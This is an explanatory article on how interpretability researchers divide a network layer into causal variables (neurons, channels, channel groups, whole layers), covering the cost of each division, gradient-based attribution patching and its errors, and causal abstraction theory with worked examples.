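# Choosing the granularity of internal variables in a neural network: neurons, channels and groups of channels

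## What counts as an internal variable of a network

An internal variable of a neural network is a quantity that the network computes between its input and its output, and that an analyst treats as a single thing with a value. A network that labels photographs turns the pixels into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and repeats this a dozen or more times before producing a label. Each round is a layer, and the numbers in between are activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often change some activations and look at what happens to the output. To do this, they have to decide whether to treat one number as a unit or group several hundred that seem to belong together. The size of these units is the granularity of the analysis, and researchers often choose it without saying so. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*,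 a survey of causal research on networks, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) complain that the field often fails to define its "basic causal units" explicitly.

### The output of a convolutional layer

The choice is easiest to see in convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images. A convolutional layer takes a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, and slides it across the input. At each place, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, explain, the layer multiplies every weight by the input number underneath it and adds up the products. Suppose the input is a tiny 4×4 image, dark (0) except for a bright strip (1) down part of its right edge, and the filter has −1 in its left column and 1 in its right column:

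```
input        filter        activation map
0 0 0 1      -1  0  1      0 3
0 0 0 1      -1  0  1      0 2
0 0 0 1      -1  0  1
0 0 0 0
```

The filter fits into the image in four places. At the top left it covers only zeros, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, its right-hand column lies on three bright pixels and the sum is 3; one step down from there, it lies on two bright pixels and a dark one, and the sum is 2. The filter gives a high number wherever the image gets brighter from left to right. The resulting 2×2 grid, which shows where that happens, is an activation map. (A real layer also adds a learned constant, the bias, to each sum, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero.)

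All four sums use the same nine weights. This is called weight sharing, and it reduces the number of weights a layer needs. EPFL's *Convolution*, a university course page, compares a layer that connects 100 outputs to every number in a 100×100 colour image, which needs three million weights, with a 3×3 filter on a single-channel image, which needs nine weights and a bias, however large the image. Weight sharing assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in every other corner.

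Weight sharing is another reason to treat the whole map as one variable, since its entries are the same measurement taken at different places. But the entries can also be treated as separate variables. Dumoulin and Visin unroll a 4×4 image into a list of 16 numbers and write the convolution as a matrix with four rows, each producing one output. Written this way, the layer has four separate outputs that use the same nine weights.

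Real inputs also have depth. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, starts from a colour image of 32×32 pixels, which is a 32×32×3 block because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A 5×5×3 filter covers all three colours, so each output number is a sum of 75 products plus a bias. The filter fits in 28×28 places and yields one 28×28 activation map. Six different filters yield six maps, which the layer stacks into a 28×28×6 block of 4,704 numbers. The next layer takes that block as its input and does the same with deeper filters.

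Each slot along the depth of the block is a channel, which is one learned detector applied with the same weights at every position. A neuron is a single number in the block, the output of one channel at one position. Taking all the channels at one position together gives a position vector, here a list of six numbers. Li and colleagues show the same block as six maps, one per channel, and as a 28×28 grid of position vectors. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) adds groupings that combine some channels with some positions, and treats how to divide the block as a design decision for whoever builds the explanation.

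### Classifiers and generators

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and bedrooms.

The generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) computes an image from a list of random numbers called the latent vector. During training, a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the training procedure adjusts the generator until that becomes hard.

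The decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) also turns a latent vector into an image, but it trains alongside an encoder. The encoder maps real images to latent vectors, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the images from those vectors. After training, the decoder can also produce new images from random latent vectors.

A channel has a different role in a generator than in a classifier. Bau and colleagues describe a channel in a generator of kitchen images that is active where lamp shades appear. This channel is part of the computation that draws the lamp shade. Calling it a lamp-shade detector would be wrong, because it activates before there is an image in which to detect anything.

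Most experiments on generator channels date from 2018 to 2020, near the end of the period when, according to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have taken over since 2021. A transformer's standard layers have no filters that slide over a picture, but they still output vectors of activations, and the analyst still has to choose which entries to treat together.

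### Variables, assignments and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables and a rule for computing each one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the deterministic version that suits neural networks, in which every variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first, with the rest held fixed, can change what the second's mechanism returns. Variables with no parents are exogenous, meaning that their values come from outside the model. The rest are endogenous.

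In a small example model, the sign := marks an assignment, which runs only from right to left. The variable Z is exogenous.

- V₁ := 2Z
- V₂ := Z + 1
- Y := V₁ + V₂

If Z is 3, then V₁ is 6, V₂ is 4 and Y is 10. An intervention replaces one of the assignments with a constant and lets the others run as before. Setting V₁ to 0 while Z stays at 3 leaves V₂ at 4, so Y drops from 10 to 4, and the difference of 6 is the effect of the intervention. No input could produce this internal state, V₁ = 0 with V₂ = 4, because the only input that makes V₁ zero is Z = 0, which also makes V₂ equal to 1. In an image generator, such a state may produce a broken picture, or a good picture of a kind the generator never makes without intervention.

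*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) describes a generator in terms of exogenous and endogenous variables. The exogenous variables are the entries of the latent vector. The network uses them to compute the endogenous variables V₁, V₂ and so on, from which it computes the image, the output Y. Each V can have many dimensions, and the paper's "paradigmatic choice" is to let each V be the complete activation map of one channel in a hidden layer. Besserve and colleagues later merge channels into larger groups.

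### Why the trained network leaves the choice open

Once a network is trained, its weights determine every activation for every input, including under any intervention. Geiger and colleagues point out that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. Someone studying a network can read every number in it exactly and overwrite it at will, whereas a meteorologist has to infer how pressure affects wind from incomplete measurements.

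The weights don't determine which numbers, or sets of numbers, to call variables. In the small model above, one could merge V₁ and V₂ into a single variable V whose value is the pair (2Z, Z + 1), and let Y be the sum of the pair. Every input would give the same output as before, but setting V₁ to 0 while leaving V₂ alone would no longer be an intervention on a whole variable, only on part of V. Or one could define S as V₁ + V₂ and let Y equal S. Then one could set S to 5 without specifying how much V₁ and V₂ each contribute. All three models describe the same arithmetic correctly, but only the original can express the fact that V₁ accounts for two thirds of Y's response to a change in Z.

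Merging variables, as with V₁ and V₂, partitions a layer's activations into non-overlapping sets, each treated as one variable. S is instead a weighted combination of activations, or direction, and several directions can draw on the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory of causal abstraction partly because the earlier theory could not build a high-level variable out of overlapping sets of low-level ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, added to the one under study, that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

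Neurons can serve as the internal variables, since they are the numbers the network stores. Mueller and colleagues accept that the full computation graph, with every component as a node, is a causal graph of the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, likewise takes the individual dimensions of hidden vectors as the variables of a low-level model. It then tests whether a researcher's simpler hypothesis, written as a separate high-level model, matches the low-level model under intervention. The neuron-level model is always true but too big for anyone to learn much from, which is why Mueller and colleagues want coarser graphs that keep the important nodes or have nodes a person can interpret.

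Treating the entire layer as one variable doesn't help either, because the only possible intervention is then to overwrite all of its activations. Suppose everything downstream in a generator depends on that layer alone, and an analyst replaces the layer's activations for one latent vector with those for another. The generator outputs the second vector's image, just as it would if given that vector directly, so the analyst learns nothing about how the layer is organized.

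The useful descriptions lie in between, and there are many of them. Which one to use depends partly on the question. Explaining why a door appears in a particular spot requires finer variables than explaining why the generator draws doors at all. The choice also depends on the trained weights, so experiments can provide evidence against the analyst's choice. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found that the objects in generated scenes tend to depend on more than one channel. An analyst who treats each channel as a separate variable might switch off one channel, see the object survive, and conclude that the channel has nothing to do with it, when several others were enough to draw the object without it.

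### "Neuron" and "unit" in the literature

The literature uses the same words for parts of a network that differ greatly in size. In a plain, non-convolutional layer, the meaning of "neuron" is fairly clear. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give the example of a neuron that receives activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, multiplies them by weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the results to output a single number, 0.666. For convolutional networks, they report that many researchers call a whole filter a neuron, so that its output is a complete map, while others call the map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it. Mueller and colleagues follow the second usage, treating a neuron as one entry of an activation vector, as do the Stanford course notes on convolutional networks, which arrange a layer's neurons along width, height and depth.

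The word "unit" is even more ambiguous. In *GAN Dissection*, each channel is a unit. The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues keeps that usage, though it calls the same channels "GAN neurons" in one figure caption. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) extend the word to any scalar function of the network's input, which includes single neurons, channels, directions and sparse autoencoder features.

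Besserve and colleagues use "unit" as the potential-outcomes tradition in statistics does, for the individual case that receives a treatment, such as one patient in a drug trial. Their unit is one latent input, and a "unit-level" causal effect is the change that an intervention makes to the image generated from that input. A reader who knows the term from *GAN Dissection* will easily mistake this for the effect of a single channel.

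From here on, "neuron" means the single number that one channel outputs at one position. "Channel" means the detector, and "activation map" means the grid of numbers the channel outputs for one input. "Unit" appears only in quotations.

### The decision on one layer

One generator that Bau and colleagues studied in both papers is a Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches. It has 15 convolutional layers and outputs 256×256-pixel images. The block at the layer they call layer4 has 8×8 positions and 512 channels, or 32,768 neurons. These can be read as 512 activation maps of 64 numbers each, or as 64 position vectors of 512 numbers each. Each position lines up with a 32×32-pixel patch of the output image, although the later layers spread its influence somewhat beyond that patch.

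*GAN Dissection* specifies a piece of such a block by a set U of channels and a set P of positions. One channel at one position is a neuron, one channel at all 64 positions is an activation map, and several channels at all positions are a group of maps.

Many of the generated churches have trees beside them. Suppose an analyst finds a channel whose map tends to be high where a tree is about to appear, and wants to know whether the channel causes the trees. Setting one of its 64 numbers to zero tests whether the channel matters for what the generator draws around one patch. Setting all 64 to zero tests whether it matters for trees anywhere in the picture. If the trees still appear, the cause may be a group that includes this channel, and the analyst has to specify the other channels in it. Each experiment tests a different claim about what causes the trees, and the analyst has to choose U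 and P before running it.

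## Listing the ways to divide a layer and counting their costs

A layer with 512 channels and activation maps of 16×16 positions outputs 131,072 numbers for each image. Dividing these numbers into small variables allows precise claims but requires many experiments. Large variables are quick to test, but an effect can come from anywhere inside them.

### What each division keeps and discards

At the finest level, each of the 131,072 neurons is a variable, so the analyst can study one channel at one place. This discards nothing, but it produces more results than anyone can read, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out about GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Mueller and colleagues like neurons because a program can go through them one by one without any added machinery. Their main reservation is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.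 If a neuron in a language model responds to both capitalized words and animal names, learning that it matters for an output doesn't tell the analyst which of the two was involved.

Grouping the 512 numbers at each position gives 256 position vectors, which suit questions about where something happens. A heat map computed from them can show that the area around a dog's ear led a classifier to output "Labrador retriever". It can't show whether the ear's shape or the fur's texture was responsible, because each vector combines the outputs of all 512 detectors.

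Grouping by channel gives 512 activation maps but loses information about position. The analyst may learn that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the label, but not where in the picture it was active. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen chose this division for a tool that displays the activations of classifiers, GANs and the image generator Stable Diffusion, because they say each channel encodes the presence of specific features. But they found that comparing channels becomes tedious beyond a few images.

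Channels can also be grouped, for example into 16 groups of 32. The analyst can then ask whether several detectors together produce the trees in a generated picture, but not what each detector contributes. Mueller and colleagues note that sets of neurons can describe more than single neurons can, but that researchers seldom study them. One reason is the number of possible sets. Another is that grouping doesn't remove polysemanticity and may make it worse, since a larger set can mix more unrelated functions.

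All these groupings cut the block parallel to its edges. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* finds its mixed groups of positions and channels by flattening the block into a table with a row for each of the 256 positions and a column for each of the 512 channels. It then applies non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table as a sum of a few simpler tables. Each simpler table has one non-negative weight per position and one per channel, and each entry is the product of its position's weight and its channel's weight. One table might have large weights for the positions on a dog's head and for the ear and fur channels. With six groups, the analyst has 6 × (256 + 512) = 4,608 weights to look at instead of 131,072 activations.

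The analyst can factorize the activations to preserve what the network detected, or the gradients to preserve what would change the output. The gradients are the rates at which the output changes as each activation increases. Factorizing the products of activation and gradient preserves what led to the present output.

These groups have two drawbacks as causal variables. They aren't a partition, because one neuron can have weight in several groups. They also fit only one image, and the article warns against reusing them on another. That is fine for explaining a single image, but a causal model of the generator needs variables that stay the same across inputs. Directions can stay the same, but there are infinitely many, so an analyst can't list and test them all.

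The coarsest choice is the whole layer. Mueller and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for someone who doesn't yet know where in a network a computation happens. Networks have so few layers that even slow methods can cover them all. But a layer has many functions at once, so intervening on all of it often has unintended side effects.

### Counting variables, runs and connections

Each intervention takes one run of the network, so testing *k* variables on *n* inputs takes *n* × *k* runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. The table applies this to the example layer. Its last column assumes a second layer of the same size, connected through 3×3 filters, and ignores the borders of the maps.

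| Each variable is | Variables | Runs for 100 inputs | Pairs of variables | Connections to the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a neuron | 131,072 | 13,107,200 | 8,589,869,056 | 603,979,776 |
| a position vector | 256 | 25,600 | 32,640 | 2,304 |
| a channel | 512 | 51,200 | 130,816 | 262,144 |
| a group of 32 channels | 16 | 1,600 | 120 | 256 |
| the whole layer | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

At 100 runs per second, testing every channel takes under nine minutes, and testing every neuron takes about a day and a half. The gap widens for pairs, which matter when two variables can substitute for each other. Testing all pairs of channels on 100 inputs takes about 13.1 million runs, almost as many as testing every neuron individually. Testing all pairs of neurons takes about 859 billion runs, which would last roughly 270 years.

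A graph of neurons is hard to work with because it has so many connections. Each of the 131,072 neurons in the second layer receives input from 3×3 positions in each of 512 channels, which makes 4,608 connections per neuron and about 604 million in total. Most of these connections repeat the same weights, because the layer has only 512 × 512 × 9 = 2,359,296 weights and uses each one at 256 positions. A graph of channels has only one connection for each pair of channels, labelled with the nine weights of its kernel. It keeps every weight but leaves out which positions are active for a given image.

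Human attention is a tighter limit than computing time. An analyst who spends five seconds on each map needs about 71 hours to look at all 51,200 maps, one per channel for each of the 100 images.

In language models, the number of neurons to consider grows with the length of the text, because the model computes each neuron once for every token (a word or piece of a word). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a text of 1,024 tokens. Working with single neurons can still be worthwhile when the analyst plans to edit the network at that level. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores either large components or single neurons. The neuron scores require more computation, but they apply directly to the units that its editing tools prune or retrain.

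### Why sets are harder than single variables

The counts so far assume that the analyst already has a partition and tests its variables one at a time or in pairs. Finding which channels belong together is much harder. A collection of *n* variables has 2ⁿ subsets, since each variable is either included or left out, so 512 channels have about 10¹⁵⁴. Restricting the search to sets of exactly 20 channels still leaves about 4 × 10³⁵ possibilities. A computer testing a billion of these per second on a single image would need about a billion times the age of the universe to test them all.

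If the effects of channels added up, the analyst could test the 512 channels one at a time and add the results to predict the effect of any set. Pruning methods, which delete filters to make a convolutional network smaller, often do add up the importance of single filters. *OrthoReg* (2020) objects that this treats filters as independent, although filter outputs within a layer tend to be highly correlated.

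A small example shows how addition fails. Suppose three channels with outputs A = 5, B = 5 and C = 1 determine how much foliage appears:

- Foliage := max(A, B) + C

The result is 6. Setting only A or only B to zero leaves it at 6, because the other is just as large. Setting only C to zero lowers it to 5. Setting A and B to zero together lowers it to 1, a far larger drop than zeroing any single channel causes. Testing one channel at a time would therefore make C look like the only channel that matters.

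### Ways to avoid testing every set

A simple shortcut is to test each channel once and keep the few with the largest effects. Greedy search does a bit better. It switches off the channel with the largest effect, keeps it off while looking for the channel that adds the most, and repeats. Choosing 20 channels from 512 this way takes 512 + 511 + … + 493 = 10,050 runs per image. Both methods can miss channels that matter only together. In the foliage example, an analyst looking for the best pair would pick C first, find that neither A nor B adds anything, and end up with a pair whose effect is 1 instead of 5. Mueller and colleagues don't regard either method as a full solution to assigning credit to groups.

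Kramár and colleagues also tested fixed blocks of variables, then searched only inside the blocks with large effects. With 16 blocks of 32 channels, an analyst might find an important channel in just 16 + 32 = 48 runs per image. The search can miss important channels if two channels in one block have opposite effects, because the block as a whole then appears not to matter.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) intervenes on many random sets of components and fits one number to each component, so that the sum of a set's numbers predicts the effect of intervening on that set. In one experiment on ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, the intervention halved the activations of the chosen components. The average correlation between predicted and true effects was above 0.75 for most set sizes between 1% and 40% of the components. These sums are useful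 for estimating the effect of a large set, but they can't represent a pair like A and B exactly because they use only one number per component.

Continuous relaxation replaces the choice to include or leave out a channel with a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the channel works normally, at 1 it is off, and in between its output is partly scaled down. The image changes gradually as these 512 numbers change, so an optimizer can adjust them all together and find channels that work only in combination. A penalty pushes most of the numbers toward 0, and rounding the result gives a set of channels. *GAN Dissection* uses a search of this kind. The search is not guaranteed to find the best set. Different starting points can lead to different sets, and a half-strength channel may not behave like one that is fully off.

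### Estimating effects from gradients

The biggest saving comes from not running most of the interventions at all. A network's gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation, and one backward pass computes all of these slopes together. If the output behaved like a straight line, the effect of an intervention would be

estimated effect = (new value − current value) × slope

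Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching, in which the analyst replaces an activation with its value from another input and runs the rest of the network. According to Kramár and colleagues, estimating the effects of all variables takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs. For 100 pairs, that makes 300 passes, whereas testing every neuron in the example layer by activation patching takes more than 13 million runs.

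The estimates also work at any granularity, because the estimate for a channel is the sum of the estimates for its 256 neurons, and the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its channels. This makes partitions easier to compare, but it again assumes that effects add up.

The straight-line estimate can also be wrong for a single variable. Suppose the output is the smaller of V and 1, and V is currently 3. A small change in V doesn't affect the output, so the slope and the estimated effect are both zero. But setting V to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of flat region made attribution patching miss important parts of language models.

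Kramár and colleagues also found that gradient estimates can be wrong when a variable affects the output along two routes that nearly cancel. If the routes contribute 10 and −9, the true effect is 1, but a 10% error in the second route turns −9 into −9.9 and shrinks the estimate to 0.1. The researchers therefore use the estimates to make a shortlist and test the top candidates exactly. This catches variables whose estimates are too high, but a variable whose estimate is too low may be left off the shortlist. In their tests on language models of up to 12 billion parameters, gradient estimates still found the most important components with less computation than searching by blocks or random sets.

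### How accurate the estimates are at different granularities

Kramár and colleagues report that Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, speculated in 2022 that its estimates may be worse for large variables such as full layers, because a larger change may have more of a nonlinear effect. The mathematics in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) supports this. If an intervention changes a neuron by δ, the true effect is the slope times δ, plus half the curvature times δ², plus smaller terms. The straight-line estimate keeps only the first term. Intervening on several neurons adds a term for every pair. For an activation map with 256 neurons, the estimate leaves out 256 curvature terms and 32,640 pair terms.

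Zhang and Wang compared gradient estimates with exact interventions in several language models. They also tested a correction that uses one more backward pass to add the curvature that the gradient estimates leave out. The table gives the range of median errors across models.

| Variable | Median error of the gradient estimate | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
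| Neuron, after the activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Neuron, before the activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Output of a layer's fully connected part (one model) | 46% | 16% |
| Entire vector passed from one layer to the next | 42–45% | 14% |

The largest variables have the largest errors, but size isn't the only factor. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, outputs dozens of numbers or more, yet its error is about as low as that of a single neuron measured after the activation function.

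The two kinds of neuron differ only in whether the analyst reads the value before or after the layer's nonlinear function. As Kramár and colleagues point out, this makes no difference to an exact intervention. With gradient estimates, the two rows do differ, and the extra error must come from replacing the activation function itself with a straight line. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in gradient estimates to nonlinear steps later in the network, but those steps are the same for both rows. Someone using gradients on a convolutional layer should therefore read its activations after the nonlinear function.

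The median error makes the method look more accurate than it is, because most components have little effect. Zhang and Wang also measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, it was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one task, a GPT-2 attention head ranked 7th in the exact test but 27th by gradient.

Estimated rankings can be more reliable in other cases. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B and found a correlation of 0.98. The top 20 heads in the two rankings overlapped by 95% and the top 150 by 91%. But the correlation between the rankings over all heads was only 0.60, so the order of the less important heads was unreliable.

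Researchers have had less success with large variables. Gradient estimates are known to be poor for the vector passed between layers. Layer normalization, a step that rescales this vector, was often suspected as a cause. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed this step from GPT-2, and the estimates did not improve.

For small variables, testing a few exactly can improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each. They tested 256 neurons per layer exactly, some chosen to be representative and the rest because their estimated effects were large. They then used the typical error in the representative sample to correct the estimates for all the untested neurons. This cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same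 computing time to test only neurons with large estimates. They caution that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a correct prediction when several change together.

These recent measurements come from transformers, and Zhang and colleagues leave other architectures to future work. An older result for convolutional networks is encouraging. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) switched off whole filters in an image classifier and compared the effects with several scores that take little compute. Activation times gradient correlated with the true effects at 0.92, while activation alone correlated at 0.07, so a highly active filter is not necessarily important. But a high correlation means only that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, and the test covered single filters in a classifier, not sets of channels in a generator.

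*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies gradient estimates to a convolutional network that reconstructs images, with whole layers as the variables. In language models, the estimates had some of their largest errors for variables of that size, and this network has only six layers, so testing them exactly takes few tests. The estimates save the most work for neurons, which take a lot of computation to test exactly. An analyst can test each of the example layer's 512 channels exactly and use gradients to suggest which sets of channels to test next.

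## Writing the chosen variables into a causal model

After dividing a layer, an analyst still has to specify how the model computes each variable and what counts as its value. A channel's value could be its whole activation map or a single summary number, such as the map's mean. The whole map is large but keeps all the information. A summary is easier to work with but can make it unclear what an intervention on the channel should do.

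### From latent inputs to an image

Besserve and colleagues call their formal description of a generator a causal generative model. For one hidden layer with N channels, it has these assignments:

- Vₖ := fₖ(Z), for each channel k from 1 to N
- Y := g(V₁, …, V_N)

Z is the latent vector and Y is the image. The function fₖ covers everything the network does to compute Vₖ, the activation map of channel k, and g covers all the layers after that. The full definition also lets endogenous variables depend on one another, so one model can include several layers. The assignments must be continuous and acyclic, and the output must depend directly only on endogenous variables.

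The maps of any one layer meet the last requirement in a plain feed-forward generator, but not in BigGAN, a larger image generator whose latent inputs also enter every block of layers directly. Fixing all the maps in a middle layer of BigGAN doesn't determine the image, because the later blocks still depend on the latents. The analyst also has to include variables from those blocks.

Besserve and colleagues trained a face generator that has a layer with 32 channels, each a map of 16×16 positions, so each Vₖ is a list of 256 numbers. An analyst can write any 256 numbers into a map, but the generator computes its maps from only 150 latent inputs. The maps it can produce therefore form a surface of at most 150 dimensions inside the 256-dimensional space. A map filled with random numbers would almost certainly lie outside that surface.

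Besserve and colleagues also expect the channels of real generators to constrain each other, like V₁ and V₂ in the small model from the first section, whose possible pairs of values form a line instead of a whole plane. Replacing a channel's map with another that the channel often produces can then put the layer in a state that no latent input leads to. They therefore distinguish faithful counterfactuals from others, and look for modules, whose values combine freely with the rest of the layer.

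Besserve and colleagues also assume that no two latent vectors give the same image. An image then determines its latent inputs and every internal variable, so an intervention turns one image into another by recovering the latents, changing an internal variable, and recomputing the output. If the latents are bounded, this assumption is enough to make the recovery continuous. A VAE's latents usually follow a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so Besserve and colleagues suggest restricting them to a range that covers most of the probability.

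### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues describe how to get from a detailed model to a coarser one. The analyst assigns each low-level variable either to a high-level variable or to a set of variables to ignore, and states which low-level values correspond to each high-level value. They show that three operations are enough to build any such correspondence:

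- Marginalization drops a variable and connects its parents directly to its children.
- Variable merge joins several variables into one, whose value is the list of their values.
- Value merge treats different values of a variable as the same value.

The generator model above can be built from a model that includes every neuron in the network, using only marginalization and variable merge. Marginalization drops the neurons outside the chosen layer, and variable merge joins the 256 neurons of each channel into one variable, a map that still holds all 256 numbers.

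Geiger and colleagues illustrate all three operations with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

- Y₁ := max(0, X₁ − X₂)
- Y₂ := max(0, X₂ − X₁)
- Y₃ := max(0, X₁ + X₂)
- Output := (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) / 2

For inputs 5 and 3, the hidden values are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Marginalizing Y₃ changes the output formula to (Y₁ + Y₂ + X₁ + X₂) / 2. Merging Y₁ and Y₂ gives a single variable, whose value for these inputs is (2, 0). A value merge then reduces this pair to 1 if X₁ is at least as large as X₂, and to 0 otherwise. The final model outputs X₁ when the merged variable is 1 and X₂ when it is 0.

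Geiger and colleagues present this final model as an exact abstraction of the network. It gives the right answer for every input but fails under some interventions. If the inputs are 5 and 3 and the pair is set to (4, 0), the value it would have for inputs 7 and 3, the network outputs (4 + 0 + 5 + 3) / 2 = 6. The final model predicts 5 for both (4, 0) and the original (2, 0), because the value merge discarded the size of the difference between the inputs, which the network's output depends on.

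Marginalization can also go wrong when variables have their own randomness. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) allow a variable to be deleted from a causal graph only if it isn't a direct cause of two others. Deleting a shared cause would leave its effects correlated, and nothing in the graph would explain the correlation. A generator's latent inputs are shared causes of this kind, so the model has to keep them. Hidden neurons add no randomness of their own, so they are safer to drop.

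### Two maps with the same mean

Joining a channel's neurons into one variable loses no information, but replacing the resulting map with its mean or maximum does. Consider two 2×2 maps from the same channel:

```
map A      map B
4 0        1 1
0 0        1 1
```

Maps A and B both have a mean of 1. A neuron in the next layer computes max(0, top-left entry − 2), so it outputs 2 for map A and 0 for map B. Setting the channel's mean to 1 therefore doesn't determine this neuron's output. If the entries can't be negative, the top-left entry can be anything from 0 to 4 while the mean stays at 1, so the output can range from 0 to 2.

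The maximum of map A doesn't determine the neuron's output, because moving the 4 to the bottom right leaves the maximum at 4 but lowers the output from 2 to 0. The top-left entry would be a suitable summary for this neuron, but a neuron at another position could depend on a different entry.

If the next step only averages the map, the mean is enough. For example, a step that computes 3 × mean gives 3 for any map with a mean of 1, including A and B. Many image classifiers average each map in their last convolutional layer before computing class scores, so an analyst who only needs those scores can replace each of these maps with its mean. The mean is not enough for a map in the middle of a generator, because the positions of its activations affect where things appear in the image. Map A might produce a small bright lamp in one corner, and map B a faint glow across the whole picture.

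### When a summary has definite effects

The two maps break a general rule, which Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, call the abstract invariance condition. Let s be the function that summarizes the detailed values, f the mechanism that computes what comes next, and t the function that summarizes the result. For any two detailed values a and b, and any setting u of the exogenous variables:

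if s(a) = s(b), then t(f(a, u)) = t(f(b, u))

The analyst may treat two values as the same only if their effects also count as the same. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model can match the detailed one on all interventions and counterfactuals exactly when the detailed model, or an equivalent one, meets this condition.

The summary t matters because the condition ignores differences the analyst chose not to record. In the two-map example, suppose the analyst records only whether the next neuron's output is above 5. With a mean of 1 and no negative entries, the output never exceeds 2, so the answer is always no. With a mean of 2, the neuron outputs 6 if all the activation is in the top-left corner and 0 if it is spread evenly. An intervention on the mean can therefore have a definite effect at one value and an indefinite effect at another.

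*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) introduced the related idea of an exact transformation. A coarse model is an exact transformation of a detailed one if intervening on the detailed model and then summarizing the outcome always gives the same result as summarizing first and then making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model. The paper also proves that averages of many variables can form such a model under suitable conditions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) similarly holds that clustering variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the interventions the analyst allows.

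*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states by their effects instead of choosing a summary first. It treats the resulting causal classes as candidate values for the coarse variable. For the neuron that computes max(0, top-left − 2), all maps with a top-left entry of 2 or less form one class, because they all give 0, and each top-left value above 2 has its own class. This is the coarsest summary that still determines the neuron's output. A real layer applies many filters at every position, so few maps are likely to have exactly the same effects, and grouping them may barely reduce the number of values.

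### The total-cholesterol case

Spirtes and Scheines study the same problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using a made-up medical example. Total cholesterol combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. Each can be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium whenever one is high and the other is low.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
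|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium can thus give a heart disease risk of 10% or 80%. The risk across the example's whole population is about 48%, so the intervention could greatly lower or greatly raise it. In a second version of the example, the risk is 30% for both combinations that give a medium total, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous. Whether a summary variable is good enough therefore depends on which effect the analyst wants to predict.

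When the effect is ambiguous, Spirtes and Scheines say the analyst can report the full range of outcomes, assign probabilities to the different ways of making the change, or say that the available information doesn't settle the matter. They warn against reporting just one of the possible outcomes as the effect. A randomized trial that used a single drug to change total cholesterol would do this, and nothing in its results would reveal the problem. Code that sets a channel's mean carries the same risk. It has to write a particular map into the network, so it always returns a precise result, even though another map with the same mean might give a different one.

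A better summary sometimes removes the ambiguity. Xia and Bareinboim simplify the cholesterol example so that heart disease becomes likely only when LDL is high and HDL is low. The sum of the two is still ambiguous, but the difference, LDL minus HDL, is 1 for the dangerous combination and 0 or −1 for all the others. Similarly, if a neuron in the next layer subtracts the value at one position of a map from the value at another, the difference between those values determines its output, but their mean doesn't.

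### Making a coarse intervention precise

Another solution is to keep the mean but specify how to change it. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) works out when this succeeds in linear models. Suppose a map has two entries, A and B, and the next step computes (3A + B) / 2. There are at least three ways to lower the mean by 1:

- Lowering both entries by 1 lowers the output by 2.
- Lowering only A by 2 lowers the output by 3.
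- Lowering only B by 2 lowers the output by 1.

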